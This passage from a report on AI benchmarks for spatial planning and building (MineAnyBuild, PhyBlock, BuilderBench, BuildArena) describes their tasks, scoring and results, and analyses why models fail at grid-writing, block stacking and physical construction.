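| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.6 | 0.336 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.3 | 0.386 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.7 | 0.312 |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.3 | 0.273 |
| People | 83.3 | 0.586 |

The two tests rank the models they share in much the same order, with only Claude Fable 5 clearly out of place. Both tests may well depend on a common ability, or the ranking may just reflect which models are better in general. Same Space or Not does not include the top three models from Blueprint-Bench 2, so its best score might already be out of date.

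The most important factor is probably what each test counts as an error. A floor plan records which rooms connect, and an agent can work this out in words, for instance from the fact that the bathroom door is visible from the hall. Moving a chair by half a metre doesn't change the plan. Blueprint-Bench 2 gives full marks for a mirror-image plan, whereas Same Space or Not requires the model to detect, among other changes, that a room has been mirrored. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found a similar split within a single test. Given two views of a scene, models scored around 50% on judging whether the views were consistent, and much better on saying which of two objects was closer to a third.

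Blueprint-Bench 2 also gives an agent more evidence. Its twenty photographs of an apartment overlap, so an agent that misreads one can often correct the mistake from another. Same Space or Not guarantees only three useful views and may add a misleading one. It also gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, while a Blueprint-Bench 2 floor plan with one wrong door still earns most of the points.

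It is less clear how much agents gain from having time and tools. In 2025, Petersson and colleagues found that agents drew no better floor plans than models that answered in one go. The agent built on GPT-5 never looked at its drawing before submitting it. Claude 4 Opus revised its drawings but described every room as fully enclosed when some weren't. Newer agents may use their time and tools better, but Blueprint-Bench 2 tests only agents, so its scores can't show whether they do. In Same Space or Not, the agent that could write code and build a 3D model got 47 of 100 questions right, one fewer than the model that had only the advice and the list of changes.

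## MineAnyBuild: writing a building plan as a grid of blocks

MineAnyBuild, introduced by Wei and colleagues in May 2025, is the first test in this report that requires a model to decide where every part of a three-dimensional structure goes. The model plans a building in Minecraft, a game whose world is made of cubic blocks, by writing out what goes in each cell of a three-dimensional grid. The best of the 13 models tested, GPT-4o, scored 41 out of 100. Developers have long since replaced all 13, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test is still useful because it shows the difficulty of telling bad planning from trouble writing a plan down.

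Wei and colleagues call the models agents, but each one answers only once.

### Five groups of tasks

The paper speaks of about 4,000 tasks, and the five groups add up to 4,616.

| Group | Tasks | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable plan | 946 | an instruction, a picture of the target and a list of materials | a short plan and a grid |
| Spatial understanding | 473 | the position of every block, and a picture | a grid |
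| Creativity | 1,419 | a brief instruction and a list of materials | a design and a grid |
| Spatial reasoning | 1,728 | pictures of block shapes | one letter, or "true" or "false" |
| Spatial commonsense | 50 | a view inside a building and a question | a short answer |

Some of these names are misleading. "Spatial understanding" means converting a list of coordinates into a grid, and "spatial reasoning" tests only mental rotation. The commonsense questions test everyday knowledge of rooms. In one, the model sees a room with a toilet and a sink and has to say whether a bed belongs there.

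The buildings come mostly from websites where Minecraft players share their work, and include houses, ships, animals and furniture. The first three groups of tasks have sizes in the ratio 2:1:3, so each of 473 buildings apparently supplies six tasks.

### From an instruction to a building

Every prompt in the executable-plan group contains the same worked example. The instruction is to build a simple, boxy wooden house, three blocks wide, three long and four high, with a solid floor and roof and some space inside for the player. The only material is oak planks, which have the number 1. The number −1 stands for air. This is the answer, layer by layer:

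| Layer | First row | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (floor) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 (roof) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The model writes these numbers as a list of layers, each a list of rows. In layers 2 and 3, the −1 in the second row is the room and the −1 in the first row is the doorway. Mineflayer, a program that controls a Minecraft player, then places the 32 planks. The result is a hut with a doorway two blocks high and standing room for one player.

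The real tasks are larger. One target in the *Supplementary Material for MineAnyBuild* is a flat picture of an apple, 12 blocks wide and 15 high, so the model has to fill in 180 cells using six materials. One version of the instruction describes the black border, red skin, highlights and stem, while the other is just "Build an apple." The model sees a picture of the apple in both versions, so much of the work is copying a picture into a grid.

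### Scoring

The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It receives pictures of the finished building and the instruction, plus a picture of the original building if the task has one, and gives grades from 1 to 10. The weights of these grades differ between the groups:

- For executable plans, completeness counts for 40%, complexity for 30% and overall looks for 30%.
- For spatial understanding, only completeness counts.
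- For creativity, the grade for creativity itself counts for 80%. Completeness, complexity, structure and looks count for 5% each.

A grid that the software cannot build scores zero. Wei and colleagues also describe a cell-by-cell comparison with the original, but they give it a weight of only 5% and in most cases leave it out.

Each mental rotation question has one right answer, so it needs no judge. For commonsense questions, GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer with one written by a person. GPT-4.1 should give at least 8 points if the answers match and at most 3 if they don't.

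To get the overall score, Wei and colleagues divide the rotation accuracy by ten, add up the five results and double the sum. For GPT-4o, that is 3.27 + 4.75 + 2.44 + 2.73 + 7.32 = 20.51, which gives 41.02 out of 100. Each group counts for a fifth of the overall score, whatever its size. GPT-4o earned 36% of its points on the 50 commonsense questions, about 1% of the test.

### Results for the 13 models

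The rotation column gives accuracy in per cent, and the other group scores are out of 10. The last column shows the percentage of grids in the executable-plan group that the software could build.

| Model | Plan | Understanding | Creativity | Rotation | Commonsense | Overall | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.27 | 4.75 | 2.73 | 24.4 | 7.32 | 41.02 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.48 | 5.07 | 3.10 | 17.6 | 6.94 | 40.70 | 96 |
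| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.53 | 4.80 | 2.73 | 16.9 | 7.52 | 40.54 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.21 | 4.63 | 3.24 | 19.8 | 6.90 | 39.92 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.87 | 2.49 | 2.71 | 25.8 | 7.12 | 35.54 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.63 | 4.19 | 2.44 | 16.0 | 6.82 | 35.36 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.08 | 2.52 | 2.38 | 26.7 | 7.14 | 33.58 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 16.0 | 6.30 | 23.30 | 78 |
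| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 19.6 | 5.54 | 20.26 | 53 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 20.4 | 5.62 | 19.24 | 69 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 20.0 | 5.66 | 18.06 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 17.0 | 5.46 | 17.88 | 51 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 19.8 | 4.94 | 15.56 | 28 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet built best, with the highest average on the three groups that require a grid, 3.88 out of 10. GPT-4o came fourth on those groups with 3.58, but ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall because it scored higher on rotation, where both models did worse than guessing.

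The bottom six are small open models. On average, only about half of their executable plans were valid grids, compared with 95% for the seven closed models. Even when valid, the plans of the three InternVL models averaged about 1, the lowest grade the judge can give. InternVL2.5-2B scored 15.56 overall, but almost nine-tenths of that came from commonsense and rotation questions.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models are weakest at rotation and at carrying out plans, and relatively strong at commonsense and understanding. Every model did score highest on commonsense, but the scales differ too much for close comparisons. The judge is told to treat the original building as an 8 in the executable-plan group and as a 10 in the understanding group, and a wrong answer to a commonsense question can earn 3 points. If right answers averaged 9 and wrong ones 2, GPT-4o's commonsense score of 7.32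 would mean it got about three-quarters of the questions right.

### Rotation scores below chance

The rotation questions use 48 shapes made of blocks, in the style of Shepard and Metzler's drawings, and three mirror images of each. In some questions, the agent must pick which of four pictures shows the same shape as the original, and in others, which one shows a different shape. The rest are true-or-false questions about whether a second picture could show the original shape rotated.

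All 13 models scored below the range that random guessing would usually produce. The highest accuracy was 26.7%, by GPT-4o mini. Some questions have two options instead of four, so guessing would get more than 25% right. Wei and colleagues don't give the split directly, but their counts of how often GPT-4o mini gave each answer imply that about 1,440 questions have four options and 288 have two. Random guessing would then get 360 + 144 = 504 of the 1,728 questions right, or 29.2%, and would usually score between 27% and 31%.

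GPT-4o mini answered "false" to all 288 true-or-false questions and chose B or C for nearly all the others. InternVL2.5-1B, which was too weak to include in the main results, gave the same answer most of the time and scored 28.5%, higher than any of the 13 models that were included.

Scores of 16% or 17% are much too low to be bad luck. Perhaps the models picked whichever shape looked most similar, which was often a mirror image. Distractors misled models in a similar way in Same Space or Not. Or some answers may have been counted as errors because they were in the wrong form. Wei and colleagues suggest that stronger models reason more deeply, which doesn't always help on hard questions. But the prompt allowed only a one-word answer, which left most of these models no room to reason.

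No person took this part of the test. For comparison, Wei and colleagues cite human accuracy of 60% to 90% on easier rotation tasks.

### Three ways to fail

Some failed plans have recognisable parts in the wrong places. When asked for the Olympic rings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made five rings but piled them over one another instead of arranging them in one plane. Wei and colleagues call this error spatial misunderstanding.

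In the second type of failure, the implementation gap, a model describes a sensible plan in words but then writes a grid that doesn't match it. The *Supplementary Material for MineAnyBuild* shows a plan for a street lamp with a copper pillar in front of a cobblestone wall. The grid that follows is a solid cube of 27 copper blocks, with no cobblestone and no lamp. Another failed output lists 1, 2, 3 and so on where the block numbers should be. Gemini 1.5 Flash often wrote grids with more than three dimensions, which is why only 74% of its grids in the understanding group were valid.

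The street lamp also illustrates the third type, collapse into boxes. When a task called for a curved or asymmetrical shape, models tended to produce a plain block or a disorganised heap. The prompt may encourage this, since its only example is a small box-shaped house. The creativity prompt uses the same house, with a cobblestone floor.

Size is another likely cause. Wei and colleagues rate the difficulty of a building with N blocks, length L, width W and height H as

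D = log(N + N × H + L × W × H) − 0.4

MineAnyBuild specifies a natural logarithm for its difficulty score, but its published values only fit a logarithm to base 10. Buildings that score up to 1.8 count as easy, and those that score 3.8 or more count as hard. A building of 400 blocks in a 20 × 20 × 20 space scores 3.81, just enough to count as hard. To plan it, the model has to write 8,000 numbers, 7,600 of which stand for air.

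In a trial with 50 creativity tasks, GPT-4o averaged 4.35 on easy buildings, 2.95 on medium ones and 0.10 on hard ones. Any valid grid scores at least 1, so at least nine in ten of the hard buildings must have scored zero because the software couldn't build them. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence of how well GPT-4o designs large buildings.

### What the judge's taste adds

For executable plans, complexity and looks together outweigh completeness, so half of an ornate house can outscore a complete but plain one, even though the complete house is the better answer to an instruction. If the half-built house gets 5 for completeness and 8 each for complexity and looks, its score is 6.8. If the complete house gets 8, 4 and 4, its score is 5.6.

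The judge is at least fairly consistent. When GPT-4.1 graded the same buildings ten times, most of its grades stayed within one point of the average. Wei and colleagues also graded 50 outputs themselves, and the rank correlation between their grades and the judge's was 0.76, where 1 means identical order. But rank correlation doesn't measure whether the judge is stricter than people are, and agreement is easier when a sample contains both failed buildings and decent ones. This level of agreement is not enough to separate the top four models, whose overall scores differ by about one point out of 100.

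Five volunteers each graded 10 or 30 sets of 13 buildings. Most of those who graded 30 sets grew tired, which can bias their grades.

In *VoxelCodeBench*, a later test by Zheng and Bordes (2026), people graded correctness and visual quality separately. GPT-5 produced the right shape in 87.9% of tasks but averaged only 5.71 out of 10 for visual quality. A single combined score would make it hard to tell an ugly building from an incorrect one. *MineCEraft* (2026) avoids this problem by grading Minecraft structures with fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

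### Planning or data formatting?

The understanding tasks give some idea of how hard the grid format itself is, because the model has nothing left to plan. One task is to build a ruined pillar with eight layers. The instructions place stone bricks in the first layer at (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), which makes a cross. If stone bricks have the number 1, the model only has to write −1, 1, −1 in the first row, 1, 1, 1 in the second and −1, 1, −1 in the third. Wei and colleagues used a program to generate these lists of positions from finished grids, and a few lines of code could convert them back into grids without a mistake.

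Yet the best score in the understanding group was 5.07, on a scale where a correct copy should get 10. GPT-4o got 48% of the original building's grade in this group, where it was given every block position, and 41% in the executable-plan group, where it had to work the positions out (3.27, against 8 for the original). The comparison is rough because only the second figure includes complexity and looks, but it suggests that most of what GPT-4o lost on planning tasks had little to do with planning. Invalid grids explain a small part of the loss, since GPT-4o's valid grids in the understanding group still averaged about 5.4.

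The prompt made the task harder than necessary by forbidding models to write anything except the grid, so they couldn't work through the layers first. The worked example also contradicts the instructions. Under the instructions, the rows of a layer run along the z axis and the numbers within a row run along the x axis, which puts the doorway of the wooden house on the north side. The plan that accompanies the grid puts it on the west side, which is correct only if the two axes are swapped. A model that followed the example instead of the instructions would produce a mirror image of its building. Nobody would notice this in a symmetrical house, but a ship or a staircase could come out wrong.

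Wei and colleagues considered having models write code instead of a grid. They chose the grid because it encourages models to plan in flat layers, and because they expected code for a complex building to become a long list of coordinates anyway. They acknowledge that the grid isn't ideal, partly because output length is limited. They also attribute the implementation gap to a weak grasp of data structures such as three-dimensional matrices, which suggests that the test partly measures formatting.

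Another block-building test supports this. In *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) gave GPT-4o mini written instructions, such as to extend a T-shaped row of green blocks. The model chose only the horizontal position and colour of each block, and ordinary code put the block in the lowest free cell of that column. With this and several other aids, the model built 94.6% of the structures correctly, compared with 65.9% when it had to write all three coordinates itself.

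The gain was smaller in a cleaner comparison on 500 tasks from a different dataset, without the other aids, where a measure of overlap between the model's blocks and the correct ones rose from 0.72 to 0.80. So height errors were common, but they were far from the only problem. The same code would not work for MineAnyBuild, because its buildings have rooms. In the wooden house, it would drop the middle block of the roof onto the floor.

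Models in MineAnyBuild also never see the finished building, so they can't correct their mistakes. *VoyagerVision* (2025) reports that adding images to an existing Minecraft agent let it complete building tasks it couldn't before, even though it could check its work only after finishing a task. BrickBench gives its agents tools to check a design.

Some of the tasks also depend on knowing Minecraft. The piano in the test consists of a quartz pillar, upside-down quartz stairs, a rail, a lantern and a potted flower. Recognising the rail as a row of keys may take experience with the game, not just with real pianos. *MineExplorer* (2026) criticises Minecraft tests in general, including MineAnyBuild, for relying on knowledge of the game, which it argues separates them from the real world.

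### Newer models

Hugging Face, which hosts the tasks, lists their last update as 28 September 2025. Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for newer models, but Wei and colleagues ran a few more models on the rotation questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 24.0% right and GPT-4.1, the judge, got 20.3%, both also below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than chance on the rotation questions in LEGO-Puzzles, so the mirror images or the one-word answers may partly explain its low score here.

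The closest later evidence on building comes from Zheng and Bordes, who tested eight models on 220 tasks in April 2026. The models wrote Python code that called ready-made functions for shapes such as spheres and arches, so they didn't have to fill in every cell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini each produced the right shape in 80.4% of tasks, close behind GPT-5. Many of the tasks are easier than building a Minecraft house, and 80 of them involve little more than placing simple shapes, patterns or letters. Zheng and Bordes found that getting the geometry right was much harder for the models than writing code that ran, particularly when a scene contained several objects.

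## PhyBlock and BuilderBench: stacking blocks so that they stand

Most blocks in Minecraft stay where the player puts them, even in mid-air, so MineAnyBuild doesn't test whether a building would stand. Two other tests from 2025 add gravity. In PhyBlock, a model plans a stack of toy blocks from a picture, and in BuilderBench, an agent builds with a simulated robot arm. In BuilderBench results from March 2026, the best agents solved over 90% of the tasks that only required placing cubes one after another, but almost none of those that also required working out a technique, such as using a temporary support.

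### Planning a stack from a picture

*PhyBlock* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 building tasks. In each task, the model receives a picture of a finished structure, a set of candidate blocks and a written instruction. The blocks come in five colours and eight shapes, including cubes, cylinders and arches. The model must choose the right blocks, each in the right orientation, and list them in an order in which they can be stacked.

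The model doesn't have to specify where each block goes. Ma and colleagues originally wanted exact positions too, but in trials, GPT and Claude models completed none of the tasks that required them.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty:

- Level 1 has up to four blocks, and the main challenge is to recognise them.
- Level 2 has fewer than six blocks in up to three layers.
- Level 3 has up to 12 blocks in up to eight layers.
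- Level 4 has up to 22 blocks.

The team built 150 structures by hand and made the rest by changing those, for instance by rotating them, so the tasks are less varied than their number suggests.

Each structure comes with a record of which blocks rest on which. A step in the model's plan counts as correct if the block has the right shape, colour and orientation and everything it rests on is already in place. The score, called F1, penalises both wrong blocks and missing ones:

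F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

In one task, GPT-4o listed ten blocks for a structure of 11, and the first three were correct. It then failed to put two orange cylinders on the yellow block that should have supported them, and everything above counted as wrong too. With three correct, seven wrong and eight missing, its F1 was 6/21, or 29%.

The table gives F1 in per cent for some of the 20 models that wrote a full plan in one go. All of them date from early 2025 or earlier.

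| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 59 | 46 | 42 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 76 | 60 | 45 | 41 | 47 |
| o1 | 71 | 51 | 42 | 40 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 45 | 39 | 36 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 38 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 65 | 44 | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 54 | 36 | 30 | 24 | 29 |
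| InternVL2.5-78B | 50 | 31 | 23 | 20 | 24 |
| Random choice | 18 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

Part of the decline from level 1 to level 4 comes from the scoring. A mistake in the second layer of an eight-layer tower can make six more layers count as wrong, while a mistake in a two-layer structure can affect at most one more. The scores also don't show how many structures a model got completely right.

Twenty people with backgrounds in robotics and related fields averaged 94.7% on a sample of 400 tasks. The sample mixed building tasks with multiple-choice questions, so there is no separate human score for building.

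### Pieces turned the wrong way

Ma and colleagues sort the mistakes into four types: choosing the right block in the wrong orientation, placing a block before its support, choosing a block that isn't in the structure, and placing one that is already there. Wrong orientation was the most persistent error, even among the strongest models. Models tended to match colour and shape but overlook orientation.

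Some errors counted as missing supports are also orientation errors. In one example, a model chose the correct yellow block for the second layer but turned it the wrong way. The block didn't count as placed, so the blocks in the next three layers, which depended on it, counted as unsupported even though their order was correct. When the team ignored orientation in the scoring, o1's results improved considerably.

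The test also includes 2,200 questions about such structures, with similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best planner, correctly answered 85% of the questions about which blocks support which, but only 47% of those about how blocks are turned relative to each other. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 83% and 35%. Random guessing would score about 24% on both.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the questions, with 70% overall. It scored 82% on properties such as shape and colour, but 64% on building order and physical consequences, such as what happens if someone removes a block. Ma and colleagues conclude that models see objects well but lack physical insight. However, their planning results suggest that the models often hadn't seen the structure correctly. Some of the low physics scores may also have other causes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14% on one kind of prediction question, well below the 27% expected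 from guessing, perhaps because it mixed up the answer options, which can be pictures.

A higher score on the questions also did not guarantee a higher score on planning. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% on the questions and 39% on planning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% and 47%.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score was almost unchanged, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about four points lower than the ordinary one. The paper is inconsistent about which errors thinking reduced. Its introduction says that thinking left both orientation errors and missing supports virtually unchanged, but its results section says that reasoning models made fewer errors with supports, though not with orientation. In many failed attempts, the model had misjudged the number or arrangement of blocks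 at the start, and more reasoning is unlikely to help once a model has misread the picture.

Practice might. *SpatialBlock* (2026) reports that training models on computer-generated block-stacking problems improved their three-dimensional reasoning, including on pictures of real scenes.

### One block at a time

In PhyBlock's other mode, the model chooses one block, sees the result in a simulator and then chooses the next. Precision is the share of placed blocks that were correct, and recall is the share of the structure's blocks that the model placed correctly. All figures are percentages.

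| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, one step at a time | F1, full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95 | 36 | 52 | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 70 | 24 | 36 | 47 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 96 | 17 | 28 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 13 | 23 | 39 |

None of the three models with both scores did better when it saw the result of each step. If the figures are accurate, GPT-4o rarely placed a wrong block. Even if every structure had 22 blocks, it would have made fewer than one wrong placement in every three tasks. Most of its attempts must then have ended early for some other reason, with nearly all of the structure missing.

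But the precision and recall labels may be swapped. For full plans at level 4, the paper's text gives 40.93% as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall, while its table lists the same figure as precision. If the labels are also swapped for GPT-4o, it eventually placed most of the blocks, after many wrong attempts. F1 would be the same either way, but the explanation would differ, and a model that stops too soon needs a different remedy from one that keeps trying the wrong block.

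### Building with a robot arm

A model tested on PhyBlock can avoid most ordering problems by listing the blocks layer by layer from the bottom up. In *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Ji and colleagues, 2025), developed at Princeton University, building from the bottom up often isn't enough.

The agent controls a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and has to build structures from cubes four centimetres wide. At each step it receives text giving the position and angle of every cube, the target positions, and whether each cube is in place. It can tell the arm to put a cube at given coordinates, hold it there or make small movements. The software can also produce pictures, but the language-model agents described here worked from text alone.

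The target consists only of the positions of the cubes' centres. The agent has to work out, by reasoning or by trial and error, how to orient the cubes, in what order to place them and whether it needs anything to prop them up.

The simplest of the hard tasks is a T made of three cubes, one at the bottom and two side by side on top. The centre of each upper cube is two centimetres from the centre of the T, exactly above the edge of the bottom cube, so an upper cube slides off at the slightest push. The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach 2.8 centimetres from the centre (half the diagonal, or 2 × √2), so the centre of each upper cube is safely above the support.

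### A stack that needs a temporary support

An object stays upright if its centre of mass is above the area that supports it. A finished structure can meet this condition even if the half-built one doesn't.

Suppose the bottom cube is centred at 0, so its top extends from −2 to 2 centimetres. The second cube sits on it, centred at 2.5, and the third sits on the second, centred at 1. The stack stands because both upper levels are supported. The second cube extends from 0.5 to 4.5, so the third cube's centre is above it, and the two upper cubes together have their centre of mass at (2.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75, just inside the edge of the bottom cube.

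An agent that places one cube at a time from the bottom up can't build this stack, because the second cube on its own has its centre half a centimetre beyond the edge. It falls before the third cube arrives to hold it down. The agent needs to do this instead:

1. Put a spare cube on the floor with its centre at 4.5.
2. Place the second cube so that it rests on both the bottom cube and the spare.
3. Add the third cube, which acts as a counterweight.
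4. Slide the spare cube out.

A list of the final positions doesn't show the spare cube. PhyBlock even counts placing a block that isn't in the picture as an error.

BuilderBench's Leaning Tower task requires this trick twice. The target has seven cubes in the tower and two on the floor. The agent must prop up an overhanging cube in the second layer, add two counterweights and only then remove the prop. A second overhanging cube, in the third layer, needs a prop two cubes high. Every cube has a place in the final target, so the agent has to take its supports apart and reuse them. Some SpaceAct tasks also need a counterweight or a jig, a device that holds a part in position.

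In another hard task, Hexagonal Portal, the agent must build two supports and then lift two cubes into place at the same time, because either cube alone would fall inwards. In a different hard task, the agent has five cubes but target positions for only three, and must work out where to put the other two so that their weight holds up an overhang.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The first version of *BuilderBench*, from October 2025, had 42 tasks. Princeton University's project page describes a small trial in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote building plans for five of the hard tasks, including the T and the Leaning Tower. The prompt included a solved example, but the models couldn't try anything out. Neither model produced a plan that would have worked for any of the five tasks.

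The current version of the paper tests agents that can try things out. They are based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The most capable ones use a method called Reflexion, in which the agent gets three attempts at each task and keeps notes on what went wrong. Ghugare and colleagues count a task as easy if an agent can solve it simply by picking up cubes and putting them down in the right places, however many there are. By this definition, 23 tasks are easy and 27 are hard. (The paper gives the total as 51.)

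The Reflexion agents had an average success rate of over 90% on the easy tasks, but nearly every agent scored zero on the hard ones. The best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, solved two of the 27 hard tasks. The agents did make some progress, which the paper measures as the share of cubes in the right place. But progress is a poor measure of whether an agent has understood a task. In the T, for example, an agent can get two of the three cubes into place without realising that the bottom one needs to turn.

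Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026) once call the Claude model "Opus 5.6" in their accompanying blog post, *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. This is evidently a slip, because the model is Opus 4.6 in the rest of the post and in the paper. Their results cover only the models of March 2026, though they have opened a public leaderboard for further results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later and may come closer to solving the hard tasks.

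For comparison, the team also trained programs from scratch by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), the kind of program BuilderBench was originally meant for. These programs built only the simplest structures and never succeeded on more complex ones, even with four cubes or fewer. Language models apparently have a lot of knowledge that helps with the easy tasks, which makes their near-total failure on the hard ones more striking.

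### What Claude Opus 4.6 tried

The blog post follows the Reflexion agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 through four hard tasks. With the T, the agent kept trying to put an upper cube on the unturned bottom one. It correctly wrote in its notes that the cube fell because only half of it rested on the one below, but it also suggested that the gripper had nudged the cube off. It reasoned that the two upper cubes might steady each other once both were in place. After its third attempt, it concluded that it could place at most two of the three cubes. It mentioned "angling" as a possible way to place all three, but dismissed it as unlikely to work. It wrote about 65,000 tokens over the three attempts.

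Another task has four cubes on the floor in a diamond pattern, so close together that they only fit if each one is turned by 45 degrees. If each centre is d centimetres from the middle, unturned cubes overlap when d is less than 4, but turned cubes fit as long as d is at least 2.8. The agent had the numbers it needed to calculate this, but it kept trying to put cubes where others were in the way. It blamed one of the gripper's two ways of grasping for being inaccurate, without ever checking whether that was true.

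The third task is to position two cubes in mid-air, one above the other. The solution is to stack them on the floor, grip both at once and lift them. After its first attempt, the agent suspected that there was an invisible platform under the target, although it had already seen a cube drop to the floor there. After its second attempt ruled this out, the agent used one cube as a base for the other, which could get only one of them into place.

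The last of the four is a leaning staircase that needs temporary supports and counterweights. After the structure collapsed, the agent noted that two cubes would rest on only half their width. But its new plan put them in the same places without support, and changed only the order and the gripper's direction of approach.

Ghugare and colleagues found that, across these failures, the agent always chose the action that seemed most likely to finish the task immediately, and hardly ever tried something just to learn from it. They also found that it planned poorly, for example by trying to put a cube where there already was one, and tended to avoid small movements like nudging.

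### Is a lack of experimenting to blame?

The agent's notes support this explanation, at least for the T. Turning the bottom cube would have taken a single command, and the agent had already considered angles. It had three attempts and never tested the idea properly. But four tasks attempted by one model, picked to illustrate failure, don't show how often a lack of experimenting was the main cause.

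Some hard tasks also require precise control. The arm doesn't avoid collisions on its own, so it can knock over cubes that the agent has already placed correctly. In the diamond task, the gripper's fingers leave no room to set down the last cube, so the agent has to nudge it into place and could fail even with the right idea.

There is no proper human comparison either. The designers solved most of the tasks themselves with the same controls, but they already knew what the tasks involved. They also included a few structures they couldn't build, so a perfect score may be impossible. Nobody has measured how many of the 27 hard tasks a newcomer would solve in three attempts.

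One objection is that language models may struggle to picture a structure from a list of coordinates. Ghugare and colleagues partly accept this, but point out that the agents solved easy tasks with as many as nine cubes from the same kind of description. Even so, coordinates may be enough for copying a structure but make it harder to notice that a cube would fit if turned.

### Reading, ordering and inventing

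Models fail at different points in PhyBlock and BuilderBench. In PhyBlock, they first go wrong when reading the picture, mainly in seeing which way a block is turned. BuilderBench gives its agents exact positions instead of pictures, and they stack cubes with few mistakes. TableTest found a similar difference when it replaced pictures with sentences. But the agents in BuilderBench were also about a year newer, and cubes are easier to handle than arches and cylinders, so the missing pictures can't explain the whole difference.

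Agents had less trouble ordering their steps than the scores suggest. Many of the support errors in PhyBlock follow from misreading a block, and the easy tasks in BuilderBench show that agents can build from the bottom up. Ordering becomes difficult when the right sequence includes a step that the target doesn't show, such as adding a prop and later removing it. The agent then has to invent a technique, which agents almost never did in March 2026.

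To separate invention from control directly, one could tell the agent to turn the bottom cube of the T, or to prop up the overhanging cube, and see whether it can then complete the task. SpaceAct does something similar by giving its agents a correct plan.

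## BuildArena: assembling machines that must work in a physics simulator

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can build structures that do a job, such as a vehicle that drives, a bridge that carries a load or a rocket that takes off, whereas a stack of cubes in BuilderBench only has to stay up. The model gets a request in words and assembles the structure from standard parts. The structure is then tested in Besiege, a computer game in which players build machines and run them under simulated gravity. In the first version of the test, from October 2025, eight models succeeded in 347 of 4,608 attempts, or 7.5%. An updated version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

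### Nine requests

There are three categories of task with three levels each. One unit is the width of a wooden block.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | drive a four-wheeled vehicle to a point 14 units away | carry a load of 2.5 × 2.5 units there | carry a load of 4 × 8 units there and back |
| Support | bridge a gap of 5 units | bridge 10 units | bridge 20 units |
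| Lift | build an engine that pushes harder than its own weight | build a rocket that takes off | build an engine and a frame separately, then join them into a rocket that takes off |

The transport loads weigh as much as 167 wooden blocks. To test a bridge, the simulator lowers it across the gap, puts a load in the middle and steadily makes the load heavier until it sinks into the gap. A bridge passes if it carries a set minimum weight.

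### How the parts go together

The model can build with six kinds of part: wooden blocks, powered wheels, water cannons, torches, braces and winches. Every build starts from a stone cube. The model attaches each new part to the centre of a free face on an existing part, and can then shift or turn it. Braces and winches instead link two existing parts.

Models receive only text, but Besiege shows its machines as pictures and has no text commands, so Xia and colleagues wrote software that reproduces the game's building rules. It describes the structure after each step, and it rejects any step that would make two parts overlap and gives the reason. To check the software, the team rebuilt a 49-block machine by hand in the game, and the positions in the two versions agreed to about a millionth of a unit.

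The same model plays several roles in turn. Planner decides on an overall design, and Drafter lists every part and the face it goes on. Reviewer calculates positions, looks for overlaps and sends the draft back for changes until it approves. Guidance then chooses each building step, and Builder turns it into a single command. For vehicles, Controller also writes a timetable of key presses, which it can revise over three trial runs. In the main test, the model can't change the structure after seeing it run.

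### A rocket from request to launch

The specifications of the parts show how much can depend on one placement. In the task of building a rocket that takes off (Lift, level 2), a water cannon can lift a mass of 1.6, but its own mass is 1.5 and the stone cube adds 0.25, so the two stay on the ground. If a torch is placed where it heats the cannon, the cannon fires steam instead of water and pushes 8.6 times as hard.

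A workable plan has seven parts:

1. Stack two wooden blocks on the stone cube. If the cube's centre is at height 0, theirs are at 1 and 2.
2. Put a cannon on the east face of the stone cube and another on the west face, both firing downwards.
3. Put a torch on the east face of the top block and another on the west face, and turn both to point down.

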